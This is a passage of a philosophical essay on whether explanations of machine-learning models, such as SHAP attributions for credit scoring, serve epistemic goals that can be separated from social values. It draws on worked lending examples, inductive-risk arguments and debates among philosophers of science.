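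Hancox-Li and Kumar say that additivity favours neatness over complexity, which is appropriate for some purposes and not for others. The examples support this, but the failures in them are epistemic. Anyone who wants to understand the multiplying model will be badly served by 5 and 5, whatever they think about fair lending. So far the argument is that no method is best for everyone, which someone with no interest in feminist philosophy could accept.

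Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics alone in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They hold that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and that when two methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed. The disagreements are substantial. In a comparison of six methods that they cite, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

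### Explaining the model apart from its setting

The second target concerns what it means to leave an input out. The Shapley formula needs a score for every subset of the inputs, but a model generally needs all its inputs to produce a score, so the method has to supply values for the ones left out.

Interventional SHAP fills in missing inputs with values from the whole population, regardless of how those inputs relate to the known ones. Observational SHAP, which many researchers call conditional SHAP, uses values typical of people who share the known inputs. If people in poorer neighbourhoods tend to have lower incomes, only observational SHAP uses an applicant's neighbourhood to estimate her income when it is missing.

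For example, suppose a lender's score is 10 times income. The lender also records how prosperous the applicant's neighbourhood is, but the formula doesn't use it. Both variables are standardised, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, so people whose neighbourhood is one unit below average have a mean income 0.8 units below average. One applicant is one unit below average on both variables, so she scores −10, while the average score is 0.

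| Facts available about the applicant | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, observational |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | −10 | −10 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0 | −8 |
| Both | −10 | −10 |

The two inputs can be added in either order, and each input's share is its average effect over both orders. Under observational SHAP, income lowers the expected score by 10 if it is added first but by only 2, from −8 to −10, if it is added second, so its share is ½(−10 − 2) = −6. Neighbourhood lowers the expected score by 8 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its share is ½(−8 + 0) = −4. Under interventional SHAP, income gets −10 in either order and neighbourhood gets 0.

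Both pairs of numbers add up to −10, so we can't use the additivity axiom to choose between them. The interventional numbers show which inputs the score responds to. If the applicant's address changes but her income doesn't, her score stays at −10. The observational numbers measure how much each fact should change your expectation of her score.

The difference is clearer for a second applicant, who lives in the same neighbourhood but has an average income. Her score is 0, and interventional SHAP gives both of her inputs 0. Observational SHAP gives neighbourhood −4 and income +4, because somebody who knew only her address would have expected a score of −8 and then raised that estimate on learning her income. These values are a reasonable account of what you learn from each fact, but they would be an absurd account of what the formula did.

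In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) called the interventional answer "true to the model" and the observational answer "true to the data". They argued that neither is always right and presented an experiment supporting each.

In the first experiment, they trained a logistic regression on real loans to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values, replaced up to ten of them one by one with the average value, and measured how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In the second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated inputs and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the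 40 genes, because it included genes that the model had dropped but that carried much the same information as those it kept.

Hancox-Li and Kumar think the loan experiment shows what is wrong with being true to the model, because most real applicants cannot change one feature without changing others. They also see a model-centred outlook in Chen and colleagues' advice to prefer the interventional version in most cases where people want an explanation.

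They are right to be suspicious of the experiment. Chen and colleagues measured the risk of default in log odds, which a logistic regression calculates by adding up weighted features. A feature's interventional value is exactly how much that total changes when somebody sets the feature to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the risk faster. The experiment confirms that interventional SHAP measures the effect of such changes well, but it could not show that applicants wanted to know that effect.

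However, observational SHAP would not serve applicants any better, because an explanation can be "true to the data" without identifying causes. In the worked example, a share of −4 for neighbourhood might persuade the applicant to move house, which would not improve her score unless it also raised her income. She needs to know what else would change if she changed one thing, and she can't learn that from a correlation of 0.8. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure association, and that they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

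The example of the regulator supports Hancox-Li and Kumar better. Suppose a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model but keeps other features that are correlated with it. Similarly, Chen and colleagues used health survey data to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no importance, while observational SHAP gave it some because it was correlated with features the model used. They suggest observational SHAP could help reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they admit there are other ways to check. If a regulator suspects discrimination by area, "neighbourhood: 0" is true but might lead them to end the inquiry too soon. "Neighbourhood: −4" would not prove discrimination either, since any model that depends on income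 alone would produce it.

### How to choose between the two versions

Before Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between the two versions of SHAP according to purpose, Kumar and colleagues argued that both have serious problems. Calculating observational SHAP exactly requires knowing how every combination of inputs relates to the remaining inputs, and twenty inputs have more than a million combinations.

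The observational numbers also depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the lender in the worked example records a second measure of neighbourhood that always equals the first. Kumar and colleagues' formula for duplicated features then gives income about −4.7 instead of −6, and the two neighbourhood measures together about −5.3 instead of −4. The score is still 10 times income. Two auditors could therefore report different figures for the same model because one of them listed an extra column.

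Interventional SHAP doesn't have this problem, but it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. A model has learned little about such cases from its training data, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary, and they affect the explanation all the same. (They also give a dishonest lender somewhere to hide.)

Researchers have not settled on one version since. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the interventional version has become dominant, and the most common software computes it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the observational version as standard. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses the observational version.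 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both on four prediction tasks with US census data. As *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) notes, the two versions give the same values when inputs are independent, but inputs in credit data seldom are.

Researchers agree more that users should choose explanation methods deliberately. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that small technical changes to a method can introduce quite different assumptions about what an explanation is, and they want researchers to pick methods whose assumptions suit their field. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes attributions also reports the assumptions behind them. In making these proposals, both groups accept much of what Hancox-Li and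 Kumar say about unqualified claims that a property is desirable, but they take no position on accountability.

### Plug-and-play software

The third target is packaging. A data scientist can apply SHAP to almost any model with a few lines of code and get a chart within minutes, without knowing how the method works. Programmers usually regard hiding details as good design because users don't have to think about them. Hancox-Li and Kumar reply that hiding SHAP's details also hides an unresolved dispute about what its numbers mean. They add that a tool can be portable in this way only if the circumstances in which people use it matter less than the tool does.

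The history of SHAP's default supports them. Kumar and colleagues point out that the inventors of KernelSHAP, a widely used algorithm for computing SHAP values, defined the values observationally. But the algorithm treats the inputs as independent, so it actually approximates the interventional version. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* recounts that researchers once treated interventional values as an easy approximation of the observational ones, and that some argued only later that the interventional values might be better in their own right. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for observational values, attributes the continued use of the interventional version to simpler computation and a convenient package.

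The interventional version of SHAP is considerably more convenient. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues spent six hours on a laptop estimating what observational SHAP required. Training a different kind of linear model, which spread credit among correlated genes by itself, took them seconds, and interventional SHAP then worked about as well. So the shortcut became the default, and a justification followed. It may still be a good justification, but most people who use the package have never had to consider it.

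### Does the answer depend on values?

The worked example shows that "How much did neighbourhood matter?" has no definite answer until someone decides what the question means. That decision should depend on the answer's purpose, which is often social, such as checking for discrimination. This part of Hancox-Li and Kumar's view seems correct.

Once the question is fixed, the answer need not depend on values. If a consumer advocate and a bank's lawyer agree to use observational SHAP with those two inputs, that population and a correlation of 0.8, both will get −6 and −4.

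In practice, analysts have to estimate how the inputs vary together, rather than being given a correlation of 0.8. Chen and colleagues list several ways to do this, which can give different results. The answer is therefore uncertain, but analysts are still estimating a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Values may well affect the separate question of whether a given margin of error is acceptable.

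Hancox-Li and Kumar could accept all of this, because their argument doesn't require the arithmetic to depend on anyone's politics. Their best reply is that people rarely choose openly which question an explanation should answer. Whoever builds the model or writes the software usually chooses without saying so, and in a way that suits people who build models. For example, a bank that reports "neighbourhood: 0" has correctly answered a question about its formula, but a customer may think it has answered a question about how it treats people from her part of town.

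There is good evidence that the choice usually goes unstated. Two papers in one month could each treat a different version as the usual one, and an algorithm could compute something other than what its inventors had defined. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, also say that explanations often don't mean what people would expect. They want the provider to attach a card that states what the reader can and cannot conclude. One of their sample cards advises a refused loan applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It also warns that the advice stops being valid if she opens a checking account, which she would have no way of knowing without the card.

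The evidence that the choice favours model builders is weaker. Interventional SHAP suits developers, who can change the formula and want to know which inputs affect the score. But it does not reliably make lenders look better. If the worked example is reversed, so that the score is 10 times neighbourhood and does not depend on income, interventional SHAP attributes the whole −10 to neighbourhood, which is what a regulator would want to see. Observational SHAP moves −4 to income, which makes the lender look more respectable. A lender that cared only about appearances would therefore want interventional SHAP for the original model and observational SHAP for the reversed one.

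The lender therefore benefits less from the default itself than from being able to choose when nobody else knows there was a choice. Explanation cards and checklists would disclose the choice, so the customer could at least tell which question the lender had answered. But the lender would still have picked the question, and a regulator who preferred the other one would need the power to make the lender answer it.

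## The view that social values enter the standards for understanding a model

A consumer advocate and a bank's lawyer who agree on a question about a model can arrive at the same numbers. Several philosophers think they would still need social values to decide whether the evidence for those numbers is good enough to accept, and whether someone who knows the numbers understands the model. If these philosophers are right, the epistemic and social goals of explanations cannot be separated when we judge explanations. This is a stronger claim than Hancox-Li and Kumar needed to make.

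### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that ethics has a place in scientific reasoning. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson adapts one of Rudner's examples, saying that engineers should be surer that a seat belt buckle will hold than that a trouser belt buckle will. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

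A little decision theory makes the argument more exact. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the harm of accepting it if it is false, and b the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected harm when

(1 − p) × a < p × b, or equivalently p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting the claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting it requires a probability above 0.5. If wrongly accepting it is 19 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 0.95. Evidence for the claim affects how probable it is, but doesn't determine how bad either mistake would be.

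Johnson applies this to a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car would need near-perfect accuracy. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, similarly describes building a two-category classifier as aiming to minimise the inductive risk of the classifier's intended uses.

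The best-known reply comes from Richard Jeffrey, who suggested in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to Jeffrey's ideal, but objects that most machine learning programs go on to classify people. A program that only reports a risk score can still influence the judge who reads it.

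Jeffrey's reply works better for explanations than for decisions. An auditor can report a 95% probability that neighbourhood's contribution to a score lies between −5 and −3. A regulator worried about accusing an honest lender and one worried about missing a dishonest lender can both use that report. Values become necessary when someone has to say outright whether the lender's explanation is accurate.

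Even if social values enter these standards, their role can be limited. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a survey of ways to tell legitimate from illegitimate value influences, includes Heather Douglas's proposal that values may help set the threshold for evidence but may not count as reasons to accept a claim. The survey classes this as a rule about the role values play, whatever the values are. Under such a rule, a lender that would lose business if its explanation were wrong can't treat that potential loss as evidence that the explanation is right.

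### Accepting a model

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) argues that values matter when people accept a model, when they explain something with it, and when they credit someone with understanding. The paper is mainly about how models help people understand the world. A hospital, for example, wants to understand pneumonia as well as its own software. Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, limits this understanding more than the model's complexity does.

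Sullivan's chief example is the pneumonia research in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers' most accurate model was an opaque neural network. Its data could identify patients who were safe to send home only if those very unlikely to die in hospital were also very unlikely to die at home. This was false for people with asthma, who depended on intensive care. The researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a more readable model of the same data and inferred that the network had probably learned it too. They never deployed the network, and Sullivan knows of no attempt to apply current explanation techniques to it directly.

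Sullivan thinks the danger to patients raised the amount of evidence needed before treating the network as a source of understanding. This seems right about how hard the researchers had to look. But they found a fact about intensive care, and the records would have been just as poor a guide to the risks of staying at home even if nobody had planned to send patients there.

Sullivan's companion paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, compares two real image classifiers. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. The other sorts photographs of faces by sexual orientation, and its developers hoped to support a hormonal theory of how sexual orientation arises. They used roughly the same method as the melanoma researchers, so the two networks are about equally opaque. Sullivan argues that the face classifier needs much stronger evidence before anyone accepts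 it as an explanation, because people have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and because gay people suffer discrimination worldwide.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of values. Doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of melanoma, whereas the link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. So even someone with no interest in the social consequences would demand more of the face classifier.

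Sullivan describes a case that is harder to reconcile with the view that accuracy is purely epistemic. Researchers studying racial bias in US police stops had records in which the officer had noted the driver's race. To reduce errors, they suggested that a third party could judge race from the licence photograph instead. Sullivan replies that deciding which record counts as the truth involves political values about racial identity. That may be so, but the choice also depends on the research question. If the question is whether officers treat people they see as black differently, the officer's impression is the right record, even if the driver would disagree with it. A study of which communities bear the burden of police stops would do better to ask the drivers.

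In the companion paper, Sullivan also holds that the more harm an error could do, the more thoroughly people have to check explanations of the model itself. To learn anything from a network, people have to extract statements such as "without this dark patch, the model would have called the mole healthy" and check that they are faithful to what the network does. Sullivan's argument is hard to fault, and it is the same as Rudner's but applied to explanations instead of hypotheses.

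### Two programs that use postcodes

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and US judges have used it in sentencing and parole decisions. Its maker keeps the algorithm secret. Sullivan imagines a second program, HRisk+, which is just as secret and complex. It estimates a person's risk of certain cancers and helps doctors choose patients for trials or extra screening. Both programs use postcodes. Sullivan imagines a district where policing methods make arrest more likely and an old toxic waste site makes cancer more likely.

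Sullivan concludes that values such as fairness help determine what an acceptable explanation contains and how much of the model's workings people need to see. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she qualifies for screening because people in her area get more cancer. A judge who refused parole because people in the prisoner's area reoffend more often would also be citing a true statistic, but the prisoner could fairly object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. Sullivan adds that a judge may not sentence a man for what his identical twin did, although a doctor may learn from what worked for a patient's twin.

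The contrast is real, but the prisoner's question has the same ambiguity as the loan applicant's. "Your postcode raised it" is as accurate an account of the score in court as in the clinic. The prisoner still lacks a justification for using postcodes, which a fuller account of the program would not provide. Sullivan writes that the prisoner needs a "reasons-based moral explanation", which suggests that the prisoner is asking for something other than an account of the model.

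Sullivan's point about relevance is stronger. Two people may ask "why this decision?", but one of them, who belongs to a group that often suffers from bias, wants to know whether bias played a part. A list of the three largest factors might satisfy the other person without telling her what she wanted to know. Every explanation leaves something out, and accuracy alone doesn't determine what it may omit. So if the epistemic goal is to understand a decision, rather than to collect truths about it, people's social circumstances affect what they need to be told. One could still reply that the two people have different questions, and that either could have asked more precisely.

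### Two flat-hunters

Some philosophers hold that stakes affect whether a person counts as knowing something, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Someone with an important meeting may need better evidence to know when a train leaves than someone with nowhere to be. Sullivan extends this view to understanding. People understand something better when they can answer more questions about what would have happened in different circumstances, and they fully understand it only when they can answer enough of them. A fire marshal who can only say "faulty wiring" doesn't properly understand why a house burned down, because she ought to know why the wiring was faulty. Sullivan thinks the number of answers required rises with the stakes, so users need to know more about a website that recommends doctors than about one that recommends news.

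In the main example, a housing website recommends flats to Zoe and Thijs with explanations that include the phrase "users like you". Zoe needs a flat quickly and knows that such websites can be biased by race, gender or nationality. Thijs can wait at least six months, has never heard of this bias, and belongs to none of the groups it usually affects. Sullivan says that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs about how the website groups its users to understand her recommendations. The website might be matching her wish for a home office and a children's playroom, or hiding some neighbourhoods because she comes from a country classed as "non-Western".

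Suppose there are twenty questions worth asking about the website, and Zoe and Thijs can each answer the same six. If the threshold is five for him and twelve for her, he understands the website and she does not, although they know the same things about it. It would be more natural to say that they understand it equally well but she needs to understand it better. Even more oddly, if Thijs's threshold is low partly because he doesn't know about the bias, reading a newspaper article about it could raise his threshold so that he no longer understands the website, even though he knows more about it. Urgency is also a doubtful reason for a higher threshold, since someone who needs a flat by Friday may sensibly settle for less information.

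A threshold makes more sense when someone has to give a verdict. For example, a regulator might let lenders use only models their staff understand, and an examiner might find that one lender's staff can answer six out of twenty questions. The regulator can't learn from studying the model whether the pass mark should be five or twelve, but could reasonably set it according to the harm the staff's ignorance could do. Examiners who disagree about the pass mark can still agree that the staff scored six.

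The score itself can also depend on social values. Counting the six questions the staff answered treats all twenty as equally important, and an examiner who gives double weight to questions about race has used a social value before she considers the pass mark. She could avoid this by reporting which questions the staff answered, but she would then no longer have a single score.

### A patient who refuses blood transfusions

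Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, object to a one-way relation between epistemology and ethics. On what they call the informativeness account, findings about a system's reliability or opacity inform ethical conclusions, but ethical considerations never lead anyone to reassess the system's explanations. They want ethics to regulate the assessment of those explanations.

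Pozzi and Durán imagine a system that diagnoses skin cancer. It reports an 89% chance that a patient's mole is a melanoma. The grounds it gives are that the mole is 98% asymmetrical and 8 mm long, when a length under 6 mm would indicate no melanoma. It then recommends chemotherapy and gives a well-structured explanation. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the diagnosis is reliable, that the recommended treatment is accurate, and that the doctor cannot confirm or dispute either. They think this is less far-fetched than it sounds. Some US doctors have to act on software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, without knowing how it classifies them, and patients have lost access to medication as a result.

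Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors may treat with a blood transfusion, but this patient's personal values rule out transfusions. According to Pozzi and Durán, the informativeness account implies that the doctor is still justified in believing the recommendation and morally justified in acting on it. They argue that the refusal should change what the doctor believes. The doctor may still believe that chemotherapy is biologically the best treatment, but not that it is the best overall. The system should use the patient's values to produce a new recommendation, such as surgery, with a new explanation.

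The doctor clearly shouldn't go ahead, but the argument depends on the word "best". "Chemotherapy is the best treatment for her" is partly a claim about tumours and partly a claim about what is good for the patient. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* suggests that values can legitimately help to support the ethical side of such mixed claims, and the doctor's change of mind fits that description well. Her refusal doesn't change the medical facts. The mole is still 8 mm long, and chemotherapy would have the same effect on the tumour. The refusal also doesn't change why the system recommended chemotherapy. The system didn't take the refusal into account, so an explanation of the recommendation can be accurate without mentioning it.

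Moreover, the doctor treats the refusal as a fact about the patient. A doctor who thinks the patient is mistaken about transfusions can still know that she refuses them and work out which treatments this rules out. The doctor needs a moral judgement to decide that the patient's refusal outweighs her physical health, and Pozzi and Durán acknowledge that some approaches to medical ethics would put her health first.

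Pozzi and Durán are more persuasive about what happens to the patient next. The system can use her scans and test results but can't take in anything she says, so it will make the same recommendation however often she refuses. They call this epistemic objectification, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for treating a person as a source of information instead of as someone who can inform others. Letting the patient speak would respect her and also fill a gap in the system's information, so the social and epistemic goals are hard to separate here in practice. But they are this hard to separate only because Pozzi and Durán exclude the possibility that a doctor simply looks for treatments that don't involve transfusions.

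Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2022), in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, also want to give ethics and epistemology equal importance. They propose an "epistemology-cum-ethics" in which people consider values explicitly at every stage of a system's design, implementation, use and assessment. People would ask whether to trust the process behind an output, not just the output, and non-experts would join experts in assessing it. Pozzi and Durán share this aim but focus on a single concrete case. They also emphasize more strongly that epistemology is normative, since it concerns what a doctor should believe.

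Neither point shows that the judgements depend on each other. A building inspector can check on one visit that a ramp will bear the load and that wheelchair users can reach it, but the ramp's location is no evidence of its strength. And a claim about what someone should believe need not be a moral claim. For example, the doctor should believe that the mole is 8 mm long because it measures 8 mm.

### Where the data run out

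Johnson's main argument would apply even to people who only weighed evidence and never gave a verdict. It starts from the fact that data are always consistent with more than one conclusion. Suppose a lender's records cover only three incomes, and that 30% of borrowers defaulted at £20,000, 20% at £30,000 and 10% at £40,000. With x as income in thousands of pounds, both of these rules fit perfectly:

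Rule A: default rate = 50 − x

Rule B: default rate = 50 − x + 0.01 × (x − 20)(x − 30)(x − 40)

For an applicant with an income of £45,000, Rule A predicts a 5% risk of default and Rule B predicts nearly 24%. The lender cannot tell from its records which rule is right, because the extra term in Rule B is zero at all three recorded incomes.

Most people would choose Rule A because it is simpler. Johnson calls principles that narrow the options like this canons of inference. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five such principles: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of the value-free ideal can admit that data alone never determine the choice, as long as people use only epistemic values like these to decide the rest. Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interest in profit could meet that condition.

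Johnson argues that the epistemic and social goals cannot be separated, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino compiled a rival list of virtues from feminist work on science, including novelty, applicability to human needs, and ontological heterogeneity (roughly, a willingness to recognise different kinds of thing instead of treating one as standard). Johnson develops Longino's comparison of the lists into two arguments against demarcation, the attempt to separate epistemic values from social ones.

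The justification argument concerns how to defend one list over the other. Consistency favours theories that agree with accepted ones, while novelty favours theories that depart from them. If accepted theories have helped to hide gender, a preference for consistency helps to keep it hidden. Defending Kuhn's list by appealing to that same list is circular. Johnson expects any further defence to mention a program's purpose and where people will use it, which are partly social matters.

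According to the constitutive argument, a virtue that looks neutral takes on the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials ignored average differences between men's and women's metabolism, so the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity in a setting where male bodies counted as the standard.

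Simplicity does favour a single dose, but giving everybody the right dose for women would have been as simple as giving everybody the right dose for men. Johnson could reply that this is the problem, because researchers who want one standard case have to get it from somewhere and will tend to get it from the society around them. That explains well how the mistake happened. It is a weaker reason for thinking that nobody can tell epistemic standards from social ones, because the amount of drug left in women's bodies exposed the mistake, and a researcher who was indifferent to sexism could have measured that.

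### Epistemic reasons in algorithm design

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a paper revised in December 2025, replies to Johnson by asking what it means to call a choice value-laden. The reply borrows a classification from Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, in which a value can justify a choice, motivate it, cause it or be affected by it. For example, suppose an analyst compares a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed:

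| Relation between the value and the choice | How it might hold here |
| --- | --- |
| Justifying reason | The comparison would help the applicant plan, which is a good reason to make it |
| Motivating reason | The analyst makes the comparison because she wants to help |
| Cause | The analyst follows a template, which a manager who cared about customers wrote years ago |
| Effect | The comparison helps the applicant get a loan, whatever the analyst intended |

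In a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward notes that people who seem to disagree about whether a choice is value-laden often mean different things. Ward also discusses an objection to the claim that values are inevitable wherever epistemic reasons run out: a scientist could always flip a coin. An analyst who chose her comparison group by coin flip would have no social motive for picking it, but her choice would still affect the applicant.

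Sterkenburg sets aside the causes and effects of machine learning projects. Nearly every project begins with a practical aim and ends by affecting people, so machine learning is trivially value-laden in those senses. Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, think that effects deserve closer study, because methods that seem neutral can promote values nobody intended. Sterkenburg could agree, since a method's effects are not reasons to think its results are true.

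Sterkenburg finds many epistemic reasons in the design of learning algorithms. A basic rule is to start with a set of candidate models and choose whichever makes the fewest errors on the training data. Theorists have proved that if the set is not too complex, and the training data are a large enough random sample, the chosen model will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best model in the set. There can therefore be an epistemic reason to prefer a simple set, because this guarantee about accuracy depends on simplicity. Other theorems show that no set suits every problem, so engineers also need assumptions about their particular problem.

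Epistemic reasons can also support those assumptions. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits from US mail. They designed it to detect the same small features everywhere in an image, because a feature that is useful in one part is likely to be useful in others. That is a reason to expect the network to be accurate, regardless of how much people value its use in sorting mail.

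Sterkenburg also thinks Johnson is too quick to infer a need for social values from a lack of epistemic justification. Johnson connects the demarcation arguments with David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. If nothing ultimately justifies such inferences, then social values don't either. Neither concern for poor borrowers nor a preference for straight lines is evidence about the default rate at £45,000.

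But Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. LeCun and colleagues took their digits from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, and treating these as representative took some judgement. Their training procedure couldn't work with a plain count of errors, so they used squared error, which was not the only reasonable substitute. Sterkenburg grants that such choices are inevitable and that epistemic considerations don't force them, doubts that anyone can neatly separate designing an algorithm from deciding what problem it should solve, and leaves the argument from inductive risk unanswered.

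These concessions are substantial, though some concern convenience more than ethics. An engineer who chooses squared error to make the calculation feasible has not relied on any view about how people should treat one another. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong in the same category as the social values Johnson has in mind.

Fairness is harder to set aside. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Some disparity is mathematically unavoidable. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. In each group, a program flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so 20% of the 500 who would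 not reoffend are falsely flagged. In the second it flags 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, so the false flags fall on 5% of the 800 who would not reoffend. As long as the program makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, equalising the false-flag rates would mean giving up one of the other two equalities.

Johnson treats the choice between these kinds of fairness as a value-laden choice of canon. Sterkenburg suggests that this choice can instead be part of stating what the program is supposed to achieve, and that engineers need further assumptions only when they try to achieve it. On Sterkenburg's description, a social value determines the goal, but engineers can still have purely epistemic reasons for thinking that one method will achieve it more often than another.

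### From learning algorithms to explanations

Johnson and Sterkenburg disagree about how programs infer models from data. Explaining a model that already exists can be a very different task. The invented lender's formula gave the refused applicant 60 − 50 = 10, and people can see why without a canon of inference. When they can read the whole formula, they can get from the data to the conclusion without relying on values.

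The gap reappears when a model is too large to follow or its owner keeps it secret, because people then have to sample its behaviour. Suppose an auditor picks 1,000 applicants at random, tries each one's details with every other neighbourhood, and finds that no decision changes. If neighbourhood made a difference for 0.3% of applicants, the chance of finding no such case would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she can say with 95% confidence that it matters for fewer than 0.3%. But 0.3% of a million applicants is 3,000 people, and she can't determine from statistics alone whether she may ignore that possibility and report that the model takes no account of neighbourhood. Testing 10,000 applicants would reduce the figure to about 300, but she would still have to decide when to stop.

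So the argument from inductive risk applies to explanations almost unchanged, but the argument from underdetermination applies less well. The auditor can keep narrowing the gap by running more tests, whereas a lender with no records of borrowers on £45,000 would have to wait for new loans. People with opposed politics would also calculate the same 0.3%, and the auditor could publish that figure without giving a verdict.

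The demarcation argument may work even better for explanations, because simplicity serves a different purpose there. A simple set of models can help an algorithm predict accurately, but a simple summary of a complicated model is meant to help the reader and is usually less accurate, so somebody has to choose where the inaccuracies will fall. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to a majority group. One summary matches the model's decisions for 98% of the majority and 68% of the minority, while another matches them for 94% of each group. The first has the better average, 95% against 94%, but it misleads nearly a third of the minority. This example supports the constitutive argument better than Ambien does, since "highest average agreement" sounds purely epistemic and favours the larger group without anyone making a factual mistake.

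Anyone can check how well each summary does for each group, but ranking the summaries requires a view about how much unequal accuracy matters. Some rankings are still better than others. Anderson, in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, proposes that values guide inquiry illegitimately when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. A lender does this if it keeps trying summaries until one omits neighbourhood. It doesn't do this if it chooses the second summary because it wants to serve both groups equally well, though others may dispute that choice.

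## The view that the two goals can be separated

Philosophers who think the epistemic and social goals can be separated usually accept that somebody has to choose what to explain and to whom, but they give three main arguments for separation. The first is that researchers can report what a model does and how uncertain they are, and leave other people to decide what follows. The second is that people who demand an explanation often want something else, such as a fair decision, and may be able to get it another way. The third is that a duty to explain comes from the harm a decision can do, not from the use of a model to make it. The first argument concerns separation in judgement, and the other two concern separation in practice.

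### Reporting probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should only report probabilities. In his main example, tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether it is probable enough to accept the hypothesis depends on what the vaccine is for, which isn't part of it. The vaccine might be for children, as most people assume, or for pet monkeys.

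Suppose the probability that the batch is clean is 0.99. If giving monkeys a bad batch is 20 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the earlier rule, p > a / (a + b), sets the threshold at 20/21, or about 0.95, and a vet should use the batch. If giving children a bad batch is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.999, and a paediatrician should throw it away. The vet and the paediatrician agree about the evidence. Once each has decided what to do with the batch, there is no further question about whether a scientist should accept that it is clean.

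Jeffrey also separates belief from action with the case of a frozen lake. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break can express exactly that by offering odds of 4 to 1. But she has to either skate or stay on the bank, because "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Jeffrey thinks scientific laws are even less suited to acceptance than batches of vaccine, since a law bears on so many decisions that a mistake about it has no single set of consequences.

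Explanations of models are often like laws in this respect. A finding that neighbourhood probably affects a lender's scores could help a data scientist look for a bug, a regulator decide whether to open an inquiry, and an applicant decide whether to complain. An auditor does better to report the probability to all three than to wait until the finding is certain enough for the regulator, because the data scientist could use even a hint.

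Jeffrey did not present this position as fully satisfactory. One difficulty is that probabilities may not be available. He notes that the most influential statisticians of the time thought that in many cases nobody could justify any particular probability. Rudner objects that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and this objection is most troublesome in those cases.

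### Claims too weak to doubt

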